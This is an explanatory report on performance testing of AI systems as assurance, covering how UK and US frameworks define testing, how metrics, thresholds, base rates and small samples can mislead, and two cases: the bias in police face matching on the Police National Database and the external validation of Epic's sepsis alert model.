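# Performance testing of AI systems as assurance: what firms measure, what they tell customers and regulators, and how the results hold up in use

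## What performance testing is and how a test result becomes evidence

Performance testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system measures how well the system does its task against quantitative requirements or benchmarks set beforehand. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare systems. For example, a hospital might require that software for reading X-rays find at least 90% of fractures. The tester runs the software on X-rays with known diagnoses, counts the errors and checks whether the software meets the requirement.

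Developers routinely run such tests for their own use, to see whether a change has made a product better or worse. The same test serves as assurance once its result goes to customers, regulators or members of the public who did not run it and must decide whether to rely on the system. They usually see an accuracy figure in a brochure, label, report or certificate rather than the test itself. The figure's value depends on details that are usually left out, such as which version of the system the tester ran, which cases they used, and who paid for the test.

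### Performance testing among the techniques of assurance

The UK government has published guidance on AI assurance since 2021, and its definition usefully separates assessing a system from reporting the findings. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a set of case studies that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened in June 2023, describes AI assurance as building confidence in AI systems by "measuring, evaluating and communicating" whether they meet relevant criteria. Those criteria may come from regulation, technical standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. In the government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how a system functions. Evaluating means assessing its risks and impacts, for example against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating means presenting the findings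 to colleagues or the public, in a report or on a dashboard and perhaps, in the long term, as a certificate.

DSIT lists performance testing among eight assurance techniques and defines it as assessing a system "with respect to predetermined quantitative requirements or benchmarks". Of the other seven, a bias audit looks for unfair bias in a system's input data or decisions. An impact assessment anticipates a system's effects on, for example, equality, human rights or the environment, and an impact evaluation examines those effects once the system is in use. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own policies or the law. Before a product reaches the market, conformity assessment establishes that it meets the expectations its maker has specified or claimed. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person has met a published standard.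 Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement.

These techniques overlap. An auditor who compares a system's error rates for women and men is running the same performance test on two groups, and the UK government's 2024 guide mentions performance testing only as a frequent part of conformity assessment. Formal verification is more distinct, because a proof covers every input within its terms, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Most of the difficulties with test results come from that difference in coverage.

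The definitions go back to December 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, set out how an assurance industry might grow. Its paper, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, took its model from accountancy, where an assurance engagement involves a party responsible for the thing under review, a practitioner who examines it and a user who relies on the finding. The engagement also needs an agreed subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence of good quality, and a conclusion. A performance test fits this scheme, with the AI system as the subject, the pass mark as the criterion and the scores as the evidence. CDEI also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, since people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or avoid one that does. For trust to match trustworthiness, someone has to assess reliably whether the system deserves trust and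 communicate the finding at a level its audience can use.

The 2023 portfolio kept CDEI's wording for performance testing and added cases from industry, with a note that inclusion does not mean government endorsement. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reported 94% familiarity with performance testing among UK industry, compared with 62% for bias audits and 61% for conformity assessments. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups wanted something shorter than a test report, and judged technology by brand, word of mouth and quality marks.

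The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) focuses on the firms that sell assurance rather than the techniques they use. The government promised a consortium to build an assurance profession, a skills framework, a map of the information that assessors need and an £11 million innovation fund. Its plans did not include certification of AI products. A year later the consortium was still working on a code of ethics and the skills framework, according to *One year on* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association techUK. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had also taken on a new Centre for AI Measurement, which the government announced in January 2026.

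The 2021 definition has lasted, but agreed test methods and pass marks have lagged behind. The 2025 roadmap describes the technical standards for AI systems and their assurance as still developing. This is a serious gap by the government's own account, since the 2024 guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

### The steps of a test

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "our assistant answers at least 95% of billing questions correctly" rather than "our assistant is helpful." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the fullest recent guidance on this point. Ten members of the network, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, produced it for outside evaluators. It tells them to write down why they are testing, then define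 precisely the ability they mean to measure and what they are leaving out. A narrow definition limits what anyone can later claim from the score and makes it possible to check construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

The tester then chooses a metric and a pass mark. The Network gives the example of a firm that uses software to screen job applicants. The firm may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the software finds, or about precision, the share of the software's picks who are strong. Software can do well on one and badly on the other, so a tester who picks the metric after seeing the results can nearly always find a flattering one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a sensible remedy in *Measure*, part of its online handbook for managing AI risk. It recommends that testers document how they chose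 their metrics, including the ones they considered and did not use.

Teams have to set the pass mark early for the same reason. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework from the Cross-Government Testing Community, recommends this to UK civil servants. The community published a beta version in June 2025, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025). At the planning stage, a team writes down the precision, recall and response time it requires and the highest error rate it will accept. It later reports results against those targets, for example "accuracy 92%, target 90%".

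The tester then chooses data. The cases should resemble those the system will meet in use, and the system must not have learned from them. The cross-government framework warns that a model scoring 99% on its training data and 85% on fresh data has memorised more than it has learned. The problem is harder with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their training text may contain questions from a public benchmark. Testers call this contamination, and the Network advises keeping questions or answers private.

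Even running the test involves choices. With a language model, the tester decides how to word each prompt, how many tries to allow and how to mark the output. Another language model often does the marking, in which case someone should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The tester also has to decide whether to measure the best the model can do, with prompts tuned to suit it, or what an ordinary user will get, since the two results can be quite different.

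After that the tester estimates the uncertainty in the score and writes the report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents a draft guide from January 2026, treats analysis and reporting as a separate stage, after choosing benchmarks and running the test. In addition to the score, an outsider needs at least the version of the system, the origin of the data, the metric, the pass mark and the margin of error.

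Shell's *Evaluating the performance of machine learning models used in the energy sector*, one of the cases in the UK portfolio, shows how this works inside a company and where it runs into difficulty. The company used about 15 deep-learning models for semantic segmentation, which means sorting the parts of an image into categories. The models ran in a cascade, with the output of one feeding the next. Specialists interpreted the final output by hand, and their interpretation fed into what Shell describes as a high-impact decision.

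Shell's team built regression tests, which run each model alone on a set of test data to show whether a new version is better or worse than the old. Integration tests run the linked models together, which is necessary because errors build up along a chain. If five models in a row each handle 98% of cases correctly, and any single error spoils the output, the chain gets only about 90% right. Statistical tests feed the models data of varying quality to find the limits within which they work. Product owners use the suite as a first check before they deploy a new model. It also helps them detect drift early, a gradual change in the incoming data or the task that leaves a model out of date.

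Shell acknowledged that it lacked high-quality, representative data for designing the tests, as well as clear metrics and thresholds. By DSIT's definition, a test without a predetermined threshold barely counts as a performance test. Shell still regarded quality control by people as the most important measure of how its models were doing. The case study describes how Shell tests its models but gives no accuracy figures. That is reasonable for an internal check, but it gives outsiders little to rely on when judging how well the models perform.

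### Where the test takes place, and who runs it

Most published scores come from tests on stored data, which are files of images, records or questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap, anyone with the file can repeat them, and rival systems can be tested on the same cases. But they don't show what happens when people use the system's output, such as when a nurse responds to an alarm or a customer misreads an answer. According to the NIST handbook, such tests can only predict effects from an approximation of how people will use the system.

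In a staged scenario, the tester arranges events and watches how the system handles them. For example, volunteers walk past a camera, or a dummy rolls into the path of a car on a closed track. The equipment and lighting are real, and the tester knows the right answer because they set up the scene. But volunteers know they are in a test, and the tester decides how often to include a case the system should detect. That frequency matters a great deal for alarms, as the arithmetic below shows.

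Testing in live operation removes the artificiality, but the correct answer is often unknown. People usually investigate the alerts a system raises but rarely check the cases it did not flag, so missed cases go uncounted unless an investigator finds them another way. An organisation can limit the harm from early mistakes by running the system for a while without acting on its output. NIST recommends testing on stored data and in simulations before any test in production, then continuing to compare the figures from live use with the earlier ones. DSIT likewise places performance testing at every stage from design to live operation.

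Who runs the test matters as much as the setting. In a first-party test, the developer examines its own product. It has full access and knows where the system is fragile, but it also has a commercial interest in a good result. In a second-party test, the buyer examines the product. A hospital or a police force can create realistic conditions by using its own records and staff, but few buyers have the skills or can see inside the product. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, is meant to help by giving organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment around their own goals.

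Third-party testing is testing by a body that neither built the system nor is buying it. Such a body can keep its test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme in which developers cannot see the data in advance. A third party also has no stake in the sale, at least when the developer is not paying it, but it depends on the developer for access, which is one of several difficulties in the young market for such services. The UK government gives another reason for outside testing in its 2025 roadmap, which says that who assures a system matters as much to the public as how they do it.

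### Errors, thresholds and base rates

Many AI systems give each input a score, such as the probability that a patient has an infection or a measure of how closely two faces match. The operator chooses an operating threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or reports a match. At that threshold, sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the system catches, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags.

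Neither rate answers the question that faces the person who receives an alert, which is how likely the alert is to be right. That quantity is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the base rate, meaning how common real cases are among those the system examines. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate examines 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real cases:

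| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The system catches 90 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 others, which makes 999 false alerts. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%, even though the system's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (99%) look excellent.

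In general, the positive predictive value equals

sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)].

When the same system is used where one person in ten is a real case, about 91% of its alerts are correct. An honestly run test on a balanced file, with as many real cases as non-cases, can therefore give a buyer a badly wrong idea of how often the alerts will be correct in use.

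Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 99% in the example, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.9% without catching anyone.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a stricter setting lowers sensitivity to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The system now finds 70 real cases and raises about 100 false alerts, so roughly 41% of its alerts are right, but it misses 30 people instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which no test can settle. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore need to be reported together, at the same threshold. A seller who quotes the sensitivity from a loose setting and the false positive rate from a strict one is claiming a combination that the system can't achieve at any setting.

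### How much a sample can prove

A test covers a limited number of cases, and a different set would have given a somewhat different score. If a system catches 90 of 100 real cases in a test, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between the low 80s and the mid 90s.

A test's limits are easiest to see when it finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

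Three hundred trials without a failure leave an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. A system that fails once in every hundred uses would pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 10,000 times over a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 takes some 30,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed therefore grows very quickly when testing alone has to show that a serious failure is rare.

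The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. If a tester makes 300 questions by rewording 30 originals, the evidence is probably closer to that from 30 trials than from 300, and 30 trials without a failure give a limit of about 10%.

The questions in a benchmark are also a sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score across all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error. In an analysis of 22 large language models on three benchmarks, NIST's researchers point out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could then truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark, even though the result gave buyers no good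 reason to expect better answers to new questions.

The same analysis shows that an average can hide differences in consistency. The models scored about 83% both on a set of word problems about small tables and on a set of puzzles about logical validity, but they were less consistent on the logic puzzles when given the same question more than once. Reliability means doing the task correctly and repeatedly under the varied conditions of use, so a tester who tries each question only once cannot measure it.

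### From a test result to a claim of trustworthiness

Inferring from a test score that a system deserves trust requires several premises. The first is that a tester ran a certain version of the system on certain inputs and obtained a certain score. The others are that the version in use is the same, that its inputs and users are similar to those in the test, and that the metric tracks what matters to the people who rely on the system. If all of these hold, the system should do about as well in use as it did in the test, within the margin of error. The pass mark then sets whether that is good enough.

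The version tested is the premise most easily overlooked. Developers retrain models, change their instructions and adjust thresholds, often without changing the product's name. The cross-government framework tells departments to retest whenever there is new data, a new model release or a change to the software around the model. Strictly, the trial count used in the rule of three also restarts after each change, so 300 trials without a failure on last year's model are evidence only about that model.

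NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, has four core functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the measure function, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should demonstrate performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and document the limits on how far its results generalise. The accompanying handbook adds that it should record the differences between the test and the place of use. NIST does not define how similar the conditions must be, so the decision falls to the organisation, which has the most to gain from a generous reading. The framework asks for regular involvement by independent assessors or by in-house experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers, so a firm can follow it without using outside assessors. NIST is now revising the framework.

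How people respond to alerts also affects results. In the worked example above, a nurse or an officer would see eleven false alerts for each correct one. They may check every alert carefully during a trial, with an evaluator present, but start dismissing alerts unread after a month of mostly false alarms. A sensitivity of 90% would then mean little, because nobody would act on the cases the system detects.

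The hardest premise to check is that the metric is the right one, because a test can be flawless in every other respect and still measure the wrong thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated marking encourages testers to measure whatever a machine can score. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice may end up measuring how often it picks the right answer from four options, because a computer can mark that in seconds.

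## Face matching on the UK Police National Database

UK police forces can try to identify an unknown person by searching the Police National Database with a picture of the person's face. The database holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month. Both figures come from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software, an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office bought the software and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it.

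The laboratory found that at some settings the software produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, and the public in December 2025.

### How a search works

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. It usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares the face with every photo in a gallery, here the custody photos, and gives each pair a similarity score. It discards photos that score below the operating threshold and returns the rest, highest score first, as a candidate list.

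A trained operator then looks through the list. If the operator thinks one of the candidates is the person in the probe, the image goes to an investigating officer, who should check it again and find other evidence before acting.

The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right photo when the person in the probe has one in the gallery. This is sensitivity, counted per search. When the person has no photo in the gallery, any candidate returned is wrong, and the false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one. Each search compares the probe with every photo in the gallery, so a bigger gallery gives more chances of a false match.

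A false match harms someone in the gallery, not the person in the probe image. The person harmed may have no connection with the crime and may not know that a search took place. Some people in the gallery were arrested once and never charged.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests using pictures of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Testers added a photo of each volunteer to a gallery of about 180,000 real Metropolitan Police custody photos, which had equal numbers of women and men and of Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the gallery and 3,914 with the volunteer's photo left out, so any candidate returned in the second set was wrong.

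With no threshold, the software put the right photo first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it always returns somebody, even when the right person is absent. The results at five thresholds show what it costs to keep the wrong people off the list:

| Threshold | True match found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
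| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, and the software missed about one true match in twelve. At 0.8, it missed only one in a hundred, but nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. The false positive rate at 0.8 was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

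At the strict setting of 0.9, results also differed by ethnicity. Of the subjects who were in the gallery, the software found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. A missed match matters less to the public than a false match, because the police lose a lead but no innocent person comes under suspicion.

At 0.8, the difference between white subjects and the others was far too large to be due to chance, but its size is less certain. The estimate for white subjects was 0.04%, and its standard error (how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample) was just as large. A false match for a single volunteer would produce that pattern, and one or two more such volunteers would have changed the ratio between the groups considerably.

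The laboratory also calculated who would appear on candidate lists if each group's share of the probes matched its share of police arrests, rather than all groups having equal shares. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the top-ranked false candidates, despite being about 7% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, against 69% of arrests. Black women's share would fall from 37% with equal numbers of probes to 9%, still far above their 1% share of arrests. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people the police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm.

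Other algorithms show similar gaps. NIST runs a continuing evaluation that tests developers' face recognition algorithms on the same photos. In 2019 it reported that many of them produced false matches more often for some groups than for others. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the top-performing system as of March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

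### From the test gallery to the real one

The volunteers' pictures were better than most of those the police work with. They were custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies, all in focus with the whole face visible. None came from CCTV. With a blurred or badly lit probe, the correct photo tends to score lower, so the software would probably find fewer than 91.9% of true matches at a threshold of 0.9. The laboratory noted that police might have to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images.

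The small number of volunteers also limits what the test can show. The testers saw no false positives at 0.9 in 3,914 searches, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, or one search in 1,300. Even that bound is optimistic, because the searches used only 401 faces, with nearly ten pictures of each. If one picture of a person resembles somebody in the gallery, the others probably do too. In the worst case, all the pictures of a person succeed or fail together, so the test amounts to 401 trials and the bound rises to about 0.75%. For the 60 Black women in the test, it would be about 5%.

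The size of the gallery matters even more. Suppose that every comparison had the same small chance of a false match and that the comparisons were independent. A gallery k times as large would then turn a false positive rate of f into

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

The national gallery is about 106 times the size of the one in the test. At that size and a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate would rise from 0.04% to about 4% for white subjects and from 5.5% to more than 99% for Black subjects, so almost every search for a Black person who was not in the database would return somebody. At a threshold of 0.9, the test could not rule out a rate of 0.08%, which would become about 8% with the national gallery.

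This is an illustration, and I would not read it as an estimate.

Both assumptions are rough. Some faces have many more lookalikes than others. If the 5.5% comes mostly from a few volunteers who would match somebody in any large gallery, adding photos raises the average much more slowly.

The two galleries also differ in make-up, which matters because false candidates mostly belong to the same group as the person in the probe. One photo in six in the test gallery was of a Black woman. If custody photos follow arrest numbers, the national figure is nearer one in a hundred, or about 190,000 photos, roughly six times the 30,000 in the test. The 9.9% rate for Black women would then grow to around 50% rather than to near certainty. For white women, with some 2.5 million photos, the 0.1% rate would grow to about 8%. The gap would narrow, but both rates would be far higher than those in the laboratory's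 table.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings more than a year before the public saw them. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, used documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to establish what happened next. The council heard the results in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

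The forces may have been right, because with poor CCTV images the higher threshold could have removed many correct candidates. In the laboratory's test, though, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven true matches in every hundred. If police images gave similar results to the volunteers' pictures, most of the candidates lost in the fall from 56% to 14% would have been the wrong people. The two percentages cannot show which happened, because they count searches that returned anyone, right or wrong. The police needed to follow up a sample of the lost candidates and count how many were correct.

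The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. Later figures do not suggest that it is strict. CaraComp, a face recognition vendor, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), its account of an official inspection, that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That share may not be comparable with the earlier 56%, and it does not measure accuracy. In a discussion of inadequate custody photos, the BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reported that Police Scotland got a potential match in just 2% of its searches.

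### What the Home Office told the public

The Home Office published the laboratory's full report on 4 December 2025, together with a short summary for general readers. In the summary, it said that at the setting police use, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where one existed. It also said that at this setting the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The summary did not name the groups or give any false positive rate.

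The 99% figure also suggests what threshold police were using, which the Home Office would not disclose. In the laboratory's table, sensitivity reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or below. If the Home Office took its figure from that table, police were using a threshold at which at least 2.7% of test searches for people not in the database returned a match, and at least 9.9% of those for Black women. The 99% figure therefore depends on the same low threshold that produced the bias.

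The Home Office said the aim was to understand how the algorithm performed "in operational environments". The laboratory classed its work as a technology evaluation, which means a test on stored images. The test used real custody photos but did not involve real investigations or officers reviewing the results.

The Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, made a similar complaint, saying that policing could not "be left to mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight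 bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*.

That criticism is fair, although the Home Office commissioned an outside test and eventually published it in full. The laboratory's independence protected the measurement but gave the laboratory no control over when others saw the results or which threshold the police chose.

### Human review as a safeguard

The Home Office's main defence is that people make every decision. A trained operator and an investigating officer both review each potential match and must seek other evidence before acting. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place, and police leaders reissued the training and guidance after the test.

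The laboratory explicitly left this step out of scope, so its results cannot show how many false candidates the reviewers reject. These candidates can be hard to reject because the software has already scored their faces as similar to the probe, and in a gallery of 19 million the most similar stranger may look very much like the person in the probe.

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe a case in which officers checked the match and still arrested the wrong man. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes after the software matched him with CCTV footage. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Police held him for nearly ten hours. His photo was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful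 arrest, in 2021, when he had been the victim of an attack.

Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it rested on the officers' own visual assessment. That assessment was the safeguard meant to catch the mistake, so the force's answer weakens the case for the safeguard. The force also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

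A single case cannot show how often review fails. Better evidence comes from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, which examined the matter at the Home Office's request and reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says inspectors found that some investigators did not know a search result was intelligence rather than evidence. Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred probes and images with several faces.

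These findings mean that the Home Office could not safely rely on review to cancel out the algorithm's errors, though they do not show that review usually fails. Police do not always log their searches, as CaraComp noted from the inspection, so the records cannot show how often review works. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but because the records are incomplete, this is weak evidence that there had been none.

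### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office also defended itself by saying it had already bought a better algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested this algorithm too, in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The algorithm found every true match, and the laboratory found no significant variation between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

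In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026. On 4 November 2026 it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces would be able to roll out the algorithm "from next year". Forces therefore could not yet use the algorithm that had tested well, and were still running searches on the one with the known problem.

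Police use an old version of the Cognitec software, 5.5, while the current one is 5.9, Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The laboratory was right to test the version in use, but its results are weak evidence of how the current version performs.

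In the November announcement the Home Office described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is a stronger claim than a finding of no significant variation. A test on a few hundred people can miss small differences between groups, and a gallery of 19 million can magnify them. A US regulator acted against another company, IntelliVision, over a similar claim to be free of bias.

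### Live face recognition

Police also use face recognition on live video. A camera scans people as they walk past, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The watchlist is far smaller than the national database, which keeps false matches down. But the number of searches is enormous because the software checks every passer-by, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police. When the software makes a false match, officers may stop the passer-by within moments. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner in London, says police detained him for 30 minutes after such a mistake.

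The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the Japanese company NEC's live system for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist and gave one false alert for about every 6,000 passers-by. If one passer-by in 6,000 were really on the watchlist, slightly more than half of the alerts would be wrong. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reported that the differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant at some settings, so, as with Cognitec, that assurance depends on which setting the force chooses.

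A trial at London railway stations in 2026 scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. A false alert rate of one in 6,000 would have produced more than 80. A smaller watchlist, a stricter threshold or repeated scans of the same commuters could explain the difference. The trial is encouraging evidence about false alerts, but it does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many wanted people, if any, walked past without setting off an alert.

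The choice of denominator can make the same trial look much better or worse. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one incorrect alert per 150,000 scans, but also about one for every 14 arrests, which is closer to what an officer needs to know when an alert comes in. Civil Liberties Australia disputed the way police had calculated their error rate.

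Results can also differ between groups when police use a live system. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its facial recognition cameras after academics found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities.

### Testing under the proposed law

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed a new law for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. The plan would require rigorous independent testing of any such technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor forces and could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also proposes giving the watchdog powers to enforce standards.

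A duty to test would not have prevented the problem with the national database. A laboratory independently tested the Cognitec algorithm and found a setting with no false positives. Police chiefs adopted a stricter setting, then abandoned it. To prevent a repeat, the rules would have to require testing at the threshold forces use and disclosure of both the test and the threshold. The Home Office mentioned neither requirement when it announced the plan.

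## Epic's sepsis alert and the labels that hospitals receive

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model meant to predict sepsis before it sets in, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Hospitals that bought the Epic Sepsis Model had Epic's own performance figures, whereas UK police chiefs had an outside laboratory's results when they chose a threshold for face searches. When researchers at one hospital checked the model in 2021, it did much worse than Epic had reported. Epic has since replaced it with a better version, but many hospitals still use the old one.

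### From score to alert

The model takes data from a patient's health record every 15 or 20 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. The original version is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns. Epic set the weights using pooled records from three health care organisations that it did not name. One input, whether the patient has received antibiotics, later caused problems.

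Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold. Epic suggested a score between five and eight, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose six (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The software alerts staff the first time a patient's score reaches that level.

Developers usually summarise such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every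 such pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

People often misread an AUC as the percentage of patients that a model classifies correctly. MedCity News (2021) made this mistake when it reported that the model, which had an AUC of 0.63 in the Michigan study, was right 63% of the time. An AUC also doesn't show how many alerts a nurse will see in a shift or how many of them will be correct.

### The test at Michigan

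Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked these figures in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a model on data from a place or period that the developer did not use. They used 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

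The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the researchers studied, the model caught about a third of sepsis cases and raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients. In a group of 1,000 stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 180 stays, and roughly one in eight of those, or about 23, would involve sepsis. It would miss the other 47 or so sepsis cases.

Some correct alerts were also of little use because doctors had already noticed the problem. The model caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed, MedCity News reported. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, said the model was "firing significantly often but only had minimal benefit above usual clinical ...".

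### Why the figures differed

Part of the disagreement was over who had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign to claim payment. A code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not the hour it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said, adding that billing codes alone were imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

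Labels based on clinical definitions can also come too late. Under Sepsis-3, an international definition that many researchers use, a patient has sepsis once there are signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model could therefore give several hours' warning of that onset and still be too late to change the treatment.

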